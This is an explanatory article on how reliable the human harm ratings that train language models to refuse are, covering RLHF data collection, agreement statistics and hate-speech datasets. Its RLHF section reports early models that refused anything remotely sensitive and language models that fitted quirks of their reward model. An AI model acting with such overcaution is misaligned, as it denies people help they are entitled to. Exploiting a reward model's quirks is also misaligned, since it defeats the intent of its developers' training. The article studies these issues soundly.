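# How reliable are the human harmlessness judgments used to train AI models to refuse?

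## How human judgments of harm train a model to refuse

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or for abuse aimed at an ethnic group. Developers can't list every such request in advance, so they have relied on people to judge how harmful prompts and answers are, and the model learns from thousands of these judgments. The research literature calls these people crowdworkers, annotators, labelers or contractors. Here, "rater" covers them all, and "item" means anything a rater judges, whether a prompt, an answer, a pair of answers or a whole conversation.

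The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it toward answers that the reward model scored highly. When producing the training data, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness even for potentially harmful requests, and left the harder design decisions for later. Anthropic addressed harm directly by collecting a separate set of harm judgments, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement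 Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

### From one request to a trained refusal

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of a borderline request. The user wants to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away, and asks about the battery, the wiring and the chance of a misfire. The request could come from a professional display crew or from someone who wants to make a bomb.

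Suppose that one of Anthropic's raters had typed it in 2022. Anthropic had asked these raters to "red-team" the model, meaning to attack it to draw out harmful answers. The model would return two answers, perhaps one with figures and one that declined. The rater would pick the more harmful answer and indicate how strong the preference was, and the conversation would continue from that answer. A typical conversation yielded about four such choices. Bai and colleagues discarded every choice marked with the weakest grade of preference, so the reward model was not trained on the closest calls. They counted all the remaining choices equally, whether the preference was mild or strong.

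Anthropic did not define harm for its raters and largely left them to their own intuitions, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. But when it began choosing which raters to keep, roughly twenty of them accounted for about 80% of the data. It chose among them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, not by how well they agreed with other raters or with anyone else. Each rater judged the conversations they had held themselves, so each pair of answers came with one person's verdict.

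The core dataset held 42,000 of these harm choices. From them, and from a similar number of choices about helpfulness, the reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model") learns to give any answer a single number. Only the differences between numbers carry meaning. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A, which for harm means finding it the less harmful, is

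P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If many raters face near-identical pairs like the fireworks one and 70% prefer the refusal, the best-fitting lead for the refusal is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If they split evenly, the best-fitting lead is zero, whether half the raters firmly believe that fireworks questions are fine or all of them clicked at random, so the score can't be used to distinguish real disagreement from carelessness.

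In the last stage, the language model writes new answers and is rewarded with the reward model's score for each, minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the collected data and 369,000 written by a language model. No rater had read the answers being scored, and most of the prompts were not written by raters either. One person's choice about pyrogen can therefore affect how the model answers questions about flares and fuses, to the extent that the reward model scores them similarly.

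The particular labels collected can affect the outcome when training runs long enough. Anthropic split its comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with both. The two sets of scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, because the language model had begun to fit quirks in one half of the data that the other half did not share.

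Early versions were also far too cautious. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who voiced any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the labels. Raters always picked the worse answer and continued from it, so the data held plenty of examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a skilful response to a harmful request. A flat "I can't answer that" was therefore probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

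A trained refusal can also depend on a few words. OpenAI's model o3, which was trained by a later method either to comply or to refuse, answered the fireworks request in full. When Yuan and colleagues asked for the same information more bluntly, opening with a demand to be told how to light a pyrogen at a distance, o3 refused outright. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it does show the kind of item that raters and models find hard.

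### Choices, safe/unsafe labels and graded scores

Anthropic collected labels in which raters chose between two answers. Such a choice only ranks the answers, which may both be acceptable or both be appalling. It has one clear advantage for reliability, because some raters call far more things harmful than others do, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is worse. Reward models learn mainly from these choices.

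To label a single item safe or unsafe, a rater has to decide where the threshold lies. The rater's strictness therefore fully affects the label, and the strict rater and the lenient one, who agreed about the ranking, may disagree here. Developers can use these labels to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. They also use classifiers outside refusal training. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 mentions safety classifiers among the tools that keep harmful or sensitive content out of the company's training data.

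Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both safety labels and comparisons. Raters marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies with a long, well-organized response. The compliant answer is ranked higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness, and it is the only one labeled "unsafe".

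Dai and colleagues trained a single "cost model", in effect a reward model for harm, on the harm rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. Setting that limit required the labels, because rankings only place answers relative to one another. The labels fix a zero point, with unsafe answers above it and safe ones below.

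With a graded score, the rater states how harmful an item is. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about today's weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a question about trafficking children across borders was the example for 100. The scored prompts form an evaluation set, a fixed collection of items on which researchers test models. Each prompt also had an intended level of harm between 0 and 1, and these levels correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings. Raters disagreed most on prompts with intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8, and the fireworks request would probably fall in that range.

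Researchers often reduce graded scores to two classes, and this affects which raters appear to agree. Yuan and colleagues had people rate the safety of answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) and counted 2 and 3 as safe. Scores of 1 and 2 therefore become opposite labels, while scores of 2 and 3 count as agreement, even though both pairs differ by one point.

### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the item the same label, and valid if it is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes individual raters in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, who scored identical content differently. When the wording varies even slightly, as in the two fireworks requests, a change in a rater's verdict is harder to interpret. The rater may have noticed a real difference in what the user seems to want,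 or may have no settled view.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their raters in the helpfulness task that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers. The raters still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click. Two raters who make this mistake on the same pair of answers will agree, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour the answer with the dead link.

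Harm judgments can fail in the same way. Two raters who know nothing about pyrotechnics may both see the word "misfire", think of bombs, and mark as harmful an answer that a display technician would call routine. Two raters may also approve a calm, well-written medical answer because neither notices that the dose is dangerous. The raters agree completely in both cases, so collecting more ratings from similar people would not reveal the mistake.

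Questions that raters answer more consistently can be worse measures of harm. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how the output would be used. Toxic text, for example, does damage in a public chatbot but is useful to an engineer training a toxicity detector. They switched to narrower yes/no questions, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class, though they kept "gives harmful advice" on the list. Raters will probably agree more readily on whether a text contains violence than on whether it might hurt someone. But a rater checking only for violence would flag a war novel and miss a polite guide to forging prescriptions.

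When an item has one right label, low reliability limits validity, because if two raters contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But it is much less clear that every harm judgment has one right answer. Suppose a display technician and a worried parent consistently disagree about the fireworks request. Their disagreement may come from knowledge or from values, and averaging their ratings hides it without correcting anything. If instead the parent says "harmful" on Monday and "fine" on Tuesday for no reason, that is random error, or label noise, and averaging more ratings will reduce it. The two cases need different remedies, and nobody can tell which one applies when each item has only a single verdict, as in Anthropic's 2022 data.

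### Where people's judgments enter training now

The leading laboratories have since shifted much of the work to written policies and to AI judges, which rate answers in place of people. Yuan and colleagues describe the method that OpenAI built into GPT-5. One reward model scores how well an answer complies with a written content policy, and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, so an answer that severely violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks request left out the figures and pointed to safety standards and certified equipment.

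Human raters later checked the automatic grading. Three to five raters judged each comparison, using 2,000 prompts and without seeing the policy. They rated 90% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version safe, against 85% for o3. The automatic grader had also favoured GPT-5 overall, but that does not establish that it agreed with the raters about individual answers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 clinicians on mental health conversations. Their tasks included writing ideal answers and rating the safety of the model's answers. Even these specialists reached the same verdict only 71 to 77% of the time.

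Paid raters still play a part in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, workers hired through data platforms help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, although the later stages of training aim at values set out in a written constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that learns to reason about written policies and follow them, and that is tested on requests drawn partly from human red-teaming. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-generated text, material made by OpenAI and its vendors, and AI-generated examples for safety among the training data, but gives no figure for how much of this consists of people's judgments of harm.

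## How agreement and reliability are calculated

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. Percent agreement is hard to interpret on its own because two raters who never read the items would still agree on some of them by chance.

Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that raters who pick at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels only a third of the time. Chance agreement is also higher when raters use one of two labels much more than the other. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, pairs of panel members judging whether caesarean sections had been appropriate agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If each member had called 80% of the operations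 appropriate at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of them, or 68%, so the lowest pair would have done worse than chance. Similarly, the clinicians' 71% agreement would be barely better than chance if they had two verdicts to choose from and gave one of them 80% of the time.

### Kappa and the base rate

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *A* for the observed agreement and *E* for the agreement expected by chance,

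κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

*E* is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters label 1,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and disagree on 50 of them, 25 in each direction. Their kappa depends heavily on how many prompts they call unsafe.

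| | Each calls half unsafe | Each calls 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 475 | 25 |
| Both say safe | 475 | 925 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the right-hand column, each rater flags 50 prompts, only 25 of which the other rater also flags. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also assigns, which is half in this case.

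Some statisticians have called this a paradox, since nearly all the labels in the right-hand column could be correct. Artstein and Poesio agree that they could be, but still defend the low value. A rater who marked everything safe without reading it would also be right about 95% of the time, so reliability depends on whether raters pick out the same rare items. This argument is convincing for refusal training, because the rare prompts are the ones the model has to learn to decline. But kappas from different datasets are hard to compare, because kappa depends on how common unsafe items are. Red-team conversations may be half unsafe and ordinary traffic almost entirely safe, and equally careful raters would get a much lower kappa on the ordinary traffic.

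Researchers also disagree on how high kappa should be, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". Many in computational linguistics want at least 0.80, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. On a scale popular in medicine, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as "moderate". The 0.47 above is therefore moderate on the medical scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by the computational linguistics standard.

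### More raters and graded scores

Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Fleiss's kappa handles any number by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If *c* raters judge an item and *n* of them choose a given label, then

agreement on the item = sum over labels of n(n − 1) / c(c − 1)

When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is 1/3. The average of these values over all items is the observed agreement *A*. Fleiss calculated *E* by pooling all the raters' labels, squaring each label's share of the total and adding the squares. The formula for kappa stays the same.

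Pooling matters when raters differ in severity. Suppose a strict rater calls 60 of 100 prompts unsafe, and a lenient rater calls only 20 unsafe, all among those 60. They never contradict each other about which prompts are worse, but they agree on only 60% of the labels. Cohen's method uses each rater's own rates, which gives a chance agreement of 44% and a kappa of 0.29. The pooled method gives 52% and 0.17. Cohen's method therefore penalizes the difference in severity less. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for testing reliability, because a single rater labels each item in most large datasets, so the labels depend heavily on how strict that rater is. The gap between the two methods is usually smaller than in this example, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows.

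Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. For graded scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so on a scale from 0 to 3, a pair of scores of 2 and 3 counts as 1 and a pair of 0 and 3 counts as 9. For plain safe/unsafe labels, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa. Alpha also handles missing ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, recommends it for messy data with many raters because the calculation uses whatever pairs of ratings exist. Crowdworkers rarely all judge the same items, so this is often why researchers choose alpha.

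### Reliability as a share of variance

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the general form:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

For harm ratings, the variance of interest comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from the raters and from error.

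The ICC is closely related to kappa. If we code "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0 in the table above, the labels have a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, when each rater calls half the prompts unsafe. The part that the two raters share is 0.475 − 0.5², or 0.225, and 0.225/0.25 is 0.90. When each rater calls 5% unsafe, the total is 0.0475, the shared part is 0.025 − 0.05², or 0.0225, and the ratio is 0.47. These ratios equal the two kappas. The unwanted variance is 0.025 in both cases, so the ratio falls only because the real variation between prompts is a tenth as large.

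A coefficient can therefore be low because the items hardly differ, even if the raters are good. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports such a case, in which the items were language models. Safety calibration was the only dimension of behaviour it covers that had a coefficient below 0.80. The coefficient was 0.60 because nearly every model scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed much.

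The ICC has several versions, which differ in how they treat raters' severity. If one rater scores every prompt exactly 20 points higher than another, the consistency version ignores the gap and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version gives less because it counts the gap as unwanted variance. An older, one-way version assumes that no such gaps exist. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to calculate all three. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, raters differ in severity and the one-way figure is misleading.

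### Generalizability theory

Each measure so far produces a single number, which doesn't show why raters disagree. Generalizability theory splits the unwanted variance into separate sources. Educational researchers developed it for problems such as essay marking, where a pupil's grade depends partly on the essay question and partly on who marks it. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, written in 1992 for the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), credits the first comprehensive account to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam.

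The theory separates the object of measurement, the thing that researchers want to score, from the facets, which are the conditions that can vary from one scoring to the next. In Brennan's example, the pupils are the objects, and the essay questions and markers are the facets. In harm labeling, the object is the item, and the rater is the most obvious facet. In a crossed design, where every rater judges every item, each rating is a sum of four parts:

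rating = grand mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how much more harmful than average the raters as a group find the item. The rater effect is the rater's severity, and the residual is whatever remains. Here are invented harm scores, from 0 to 100, for the display technician and the worried parent from the previous section.

| Prompt about | Technician | Parent | Mean |
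|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a lock | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Lighting fireworks | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Forging a prescription | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The fireworks prompt has an item effect of zero because its mean equals the grand mean of 50. The parent's severity is +10, so her predicted score for the prompt is 60. She gave it 70, so the residual is 10.

To estimate the variance components, researchers first compute a "mean square" for each source. For items, they take each prompt's distance from the grand mean, square it, add up the squares, multiply by the number of raters and divide by the number of items minus one. This gives (1,600 + 0 + 1,600) × 2 / 2, or 3,200. The matching calculation for raters gives 600. For the residual, the squares add up to 400, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) gives 200. Noise inflates the first two figures, so the formulas in NCME's *An Overview of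 Generalizability Theory* subtract it:

item variance = (3,200 − 200) / 2 raters = 1,500

rater variance = (600 − 200) / 3 items = 133

residual variance = 200

Items account for 82% of the total, severity for 7% and the residual for 11%. Six scores are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, and these prompts differ much more obviously than most. The section "Studies in which every rater judges every item" gives estimates from real harm ratings.

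### What the residual mixes together

The parent's extra 10 points on the fireworks prompt could have several causes. She may have a lasting worry about explosives that the technician doesn't share, which would be a rater-by-item interaction. Or she may have read about an accident that morning, or moved the slider carelessly. Because she scored the prompt only once, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

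Collecting more items or more raters does not solve this problem. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, analysed 14,400 scores but had only one for each combination of conditions, so it had to treat the highest-order interaction as part of the error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) split its variance into 31 parts, and it too could not separate the last part, the highest-order interaction, from error.

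Asking the same raters to judge the same items again does help. Occasion then becomes a second facet, and the variance has seven components: item, rater, occasion, their three two-way interactions, and a final term that still combines the three-way interaction with error. The parent's lasting worry about explosives now counts as item-by-rater variance. If she judges everything more harshly after a bad night, that is rater-by-occasion variance. If a fireworks accident in the news makes all the raters more cautious about fireworks for a week, that is item-by-occasion variance.

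Researchers can treat instructions as another facet by having raters judge the same items under two or more sets of guidelines. Fully crossing items, raters, occasions and instructions gives fifteen variance components. A large item-by-instruction component would mean that the guidelines change which prompts raters judge harmful. For example, a rule that exempts licensed trades would lower the fireworks prompt's score but not the forged prescription prompt's.

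Most studies use one set of instructions and collect ratings on one occasion, and NCME warns that this "problem of one" biases the reliability estimate. The bias can make raters look more reliable than they are. If all the raters work on the morning after the accident, their fireworks scores rise together, and the analysis treats the rise as a real property of the prompt. Similarly, a single policy can produce high agreement that would disappear once the company rewrote the policy.

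### Ranking items or applying a threshold

Once the components are known, researchers can predict how reliable the average of *n* raters would be. There are two coefficients, for two uses of the scores:

relative coefficient = item / (item + residual / n)

absolute coefficient = item / (item + (rater + residual) / n)

The relative coefficient, which Brennan calls the generalizability coefficient, applies when scores are only used to rank items. If the same raters score every item, a strict rater raises all the scores equally without changing their order, so the rater's strictness doesn't affect the coefficient. The absolute coefficient, which Brennan calls the "index of dependability", applies when the level of the score matters. With one rater, the two coefficients match the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC.

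Refusal decisions require the absolute coefficient because the model compares a request's harm with a fixed threshold, and a strict set of raters would put more requests above that threshold. The relative coefficient suits choices between two answers.

Suppose 30% of the variance comes from items, 10% from severity and 60% from the residual. For three raters, the relative coefficient is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60/3), or 0.60, and the absolute coefficient is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/3), or 0.56.

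| Raters per item | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The first few extra raters raise reliability the most. Going from one rater to three nearly doubles both coefficients. Reaching 0.90 on the absolute coefficient would take 21 raters for every item, and developers are unlikely to pay for that many across a whole training set.

The relative column applies only if the same people judge every prompt. In crowdwork, each prompt often goes to a different set of raters, so one may get strict raters and the next lenient ones. Differences in severity then affect the order of the prompts as well as their scores. This makes the relative error as large as the absolute error, so the right-hand column is correct for both uses.

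Even a good coefficient is an average over easy and hard items. Suppose the scores in this example run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25. The average of three raters then has a standard error of about 12 points. If the threshold is 50 and errors follow a bell curve, the three-rater average almost never falls below the threshold for a prompt that the whole pool of raters would score at 80, but it does so about a third of the time for a prompt the pool would score at 55.

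When raters are the only facet, an older shortcut gives the same predictions. The Spearman–Brown formula needs only the reliability *R* of a single rating:

reliability of the average of n raters = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Putting 0.30 and three raters into the formula gives 0.56 again. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 raters scored how similar 353 pairs of words are. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, and the two sets of averages agreed at 0.94. The formula's predictions from two ratings per pair were close to the measured values. Wong and Paritosh complain that many papers publish averaged labels but report only the reliability of single ones, which makes the published data look less reliable than they are.

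The Spearman–Brown shortcut fails when there is a second facet. In Brennan's essay example, each pupil answers three questions, two markers score every answer, and the relative coefficient is 0.74. The shortcut predicts that doubling the number of questions will raise it to 0.85. The true figure is 0.82, because extra questions don't average out the quirks of the same two markers.

A similar mistake in harm labeling is to ask the same rater again instead of asking a new one. If the 60% residual consists of 40% lasting interaction and 20% random error, three raters who each judge once give a relative coefficient of 0.60. One rater who judges three times gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20/3), or 0.39, because repetition averages out the random error but not the rater's personal view. If the residual were instead 10% interaction and 50% error, one rater judging three times would reach 0.53, close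 to the 0.60 from three raters.

### Random and fixed raters

These calculations treat the raters as a random sample from a larger pool of people who could have done the work. The usual reason, given in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), is that researchers want conclusions that hold beyond the raters in the study.

A company could also treat its raters as fixed. If the same three people will judge every item from now on, their lasting views become part of what the company is measuring, and only random error lowers reliability. With the 40/20 split, the relative coefficient for three raters rises from 0.60 to (0.30 + 0.40/3) / (0.30 + 0.40/3 + 0.20/3), or 0.87. The raters are no more careful than before, but the coefficient now measures how consistently these three would repeat their judgments, instead of how closely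 another three would match them. Brennan's example shows a similar rise, from 0.74 to 0.88, when the essay questions are fixed, and he warns that the result then doesn't apply to other questions.

Showing only that these particular raters agree would do little to justify using their labels for a chatbot with millions of users. When a small group of raters produces most of the data, as at Anthropic in 2022, the labels may be very repeatable within that group and still differ from what another group would have chosen. The random-rater coefficient addresses this, but only for the pool from which the raters came, so results from a sample of English-speaking contractors can't be generalised to everybody.

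### The trouble with yes/no labels

The variance formulas were made for numerical scores, and many harm labels are just "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers can code these as 0 and 1, but the noise then depends on how likely a rater is to call the item unsafe. If that probability is *p*, the random variance of the label is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half, and close to zero for items that nobody finds difficult. A single residual figure for the dataset averages over easy and borderline prompts, so it understates the noise on the borderline ones, which matter most for setting a refusal policy.

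The alternative is to assume that each rater has a graded sense of harm and says "unsafe" once it passes a personal threshold. A rater's severity is then the position of that threshold, and researchers estimate the variance components on the hidden scale. Stanford AIMS Lab describes both approaches. Reliability on the hidden scale leaves out the noise of turning a probability into a yes or no, so it is higher than reliability calculated from the labels. Two studies that use different scales can therefore report quite different coefficients for equally consistent raters.

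The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a mean, but Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for the majority verdict of several raters on a yes/no question. They therefore measure reliability directly by having two separate panels label the same items and calculating kappa between the two sets of majority verdicts, which requires twice as many labels.

### Single labels and averages over many items

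Many individually unreliable labels can add up to a reliable total. In the Stanford chapter, AI models answer benchmark questions, and a single answer measures a model's ability with a reliability of only about 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for a hundred such answers combined. The model is the object of measurement, and the questions are a facet to average over.

Harm ratings work similarly when the aim is to compare two chatbots rather than judge one prompt. If one rater scores 1,000 answers, with the variance shares and 25-point standard deviation from the worked example, chance differences between answers and the residual together add less than one point of error to the average. The rater's severity adds about eight points, however many answers the rater scores, because a strict rater is strict throughout. If ten raters share the work equally, that falls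 to about 2.5 points. If the same rater scores both chatbots, severity cancels out of the difference between them. An evaluation can therefore show convincingly that one model is safer than another even if many of the individual labels would change with a different rater.

Averaging over more items stops improving reliability when the important variation comes from other sources. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks. Gringras tested the models both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps or as part of a team. The generalizability analysis used five models as the objects of measurement and the benchmarks and scaffolds as the facets, or measurement conditions, and gave a coefficient of 0.251.

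That number is lower than the 0.30 for a single rater in the worked example, but the two are almost impossible to compare because Gringras's facets don't include human raters. Software and an AI judge did the scoring. The coefficient is low mainly because the models' rankings changed from one benchmark to the next. This model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance, and adding thousands of questions from the same four benchmarks would not have reduced it. Gringras estimated that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

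With only five models, the estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, and other reasonable ways of handling the data gave values between 0.00 and 0.58. The result is a good reason not to rank models by one combined safety score, but it doesn't measure whether two people would agree about the fireworks request.

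## Agreement among raters in hate speech and toxicity datasets

Much of the published evidence on agreement about harmful text comes from content moderation. Researchers pay people to label tweets and comments as hateful, toxic or acceptable, and use the labels to train filters for social media. These judgments are simpler than many that AI developers ask for, because raters don't have to guess what a user will do with an answer. Even so, chance-corrected agreement coefficients for posts from real platforms mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.65, below the 0.67 that many computational linguists want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

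### Posts from real platforms

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to measure agreement among raters, using German tweets about the European refugee crisis. The team searched for hashtags that people can use as insults, removed tweets that were hard to understand, and kept 541. Two of six researchers rated each tweet. The raters knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38.

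Ross and colleagues then asked 56 internet users whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Twenty-five of the users saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The definition did not consistently raise agreement, but it made users more willing to ban tweets. Those who saw it would have banned 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the group without a definition.

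The two groups' averages agreed much better than the individuals did. The share of people calling each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups, which is about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If one person's answer has a reliability of 0.2, the averages of 25 and 31 people have reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.89, and should correlate at about 0.87. Twenty tweets are too few to test this prediction precisely, but the tweets evidently differed in ways that the average of many people's answers showed more reliably than one person's answer.

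Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, asked crowdworkers whether comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack. They collected at least ten judgments on each of 115,737 comments, and alpha was 0.45. They had already tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement, and they removed raters who failed test questions. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports a similar alpha, 0.53, from 40 undergraduates who judged 1,089 of the same comments.

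The alpha of 0.45 was calculated on a mixture of two samples. About a third of the comments were chosen at random, and the rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. A majority of raters saw an attack in 0.9% of the random comments and 16.9% of the others. Alpha would probably have been lower on the random comments alone, because attacks were so rare there. But 0.45 is the reliability of one rater's label. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten raters' labels has a reliability of 0.89.

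More training does not seem to raise agreement much. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained six students over three rounds, then had them relabel texts from five existing datasets as toxic or not. The students' alpha was 0.56, compared with the paper's listed figures of 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for Social Bias Frames and 0.64 for ToxiGen, a dataset of texts written by a language model. The students agreed better, at 0.66, about which social group a text was aimed at, probably because identifying the group depends more on reading the text than on judging it.

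*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest labeling effort in the field. Three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets, sampled from one day on Twitter, as hateful, offensive or neutral according to Twitter's own policy. Fleiss's kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Only about 0.3% of the tweets were hateful, so raters could have disagreed about nearly all of those without lowering the overall kappa much. The 0.50 mostly reflects how well they separated offensive tweets from neutral ones.

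The same raters also marked scams and adult content on some of the tweets. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but the average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. Scams were rare and hard to recognize, which the raw percentage did not reflect.

Some higher values come from small samples. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 on 500 tweets, and only for whether a tweet was offensive. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, report 0.65 for toxicity in song segments. Four raters judged 158 of the segments, and a single rater judged each of the other 2,238. Most of the final labels are therefore less reliable than Wulczyn's ten-person averages, even though the published coefficient is higher.

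Agreement coefficients are also unstable in small samples. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two raters agreed on 96 of 100 Reddit comments and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that they flagged about five of the same comments and disagreed on four. If they had agreed on one more comment, kappa would have risen to roughly 0.77.

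### When the coefficient matters more than the raters

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of tweets, used several machine learning models to pick out the likely hateful ones, and had three crowdworkers judge each of those. They avoided keyword searches because these miss hate expressed in ordinary words. Raw agreement was 72%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.16. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, was 0.58 for the same labels.

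AC1 differs from Fleiss's kappa only in its estimate of chance agreement. If a proportion *p* of all ratings are "hateful", chance agreement is 2p(1 − p) under AC1 and p² + (1 − p)² under Fleiss's kappa. The published figures fit a *p* of about 21%, which makes chance agreement 0.33 under AC1 and 0.67 under Fleiss's kappa.

Kappa is a better guide here than AC1, although Rahman and colleagues point out that some statisticians consider AC1 more robust. AC1 scores are much too high when labels are rare. Two raters who each flag 5% of posts at random would score 0.90 on AC1 and zero on kappa.

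### Test cases written to be clear

Agreement is far higher on test suites, which are sets of short texts that researchers write to find a hate speech detector's weak points. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,901 such texts, mostly made from templates by swapping one group's name for another. The hateful case "I hate immigrants", for example, has the harmless counterpart "I love immigrants". Five trained raters judged each case, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.93.

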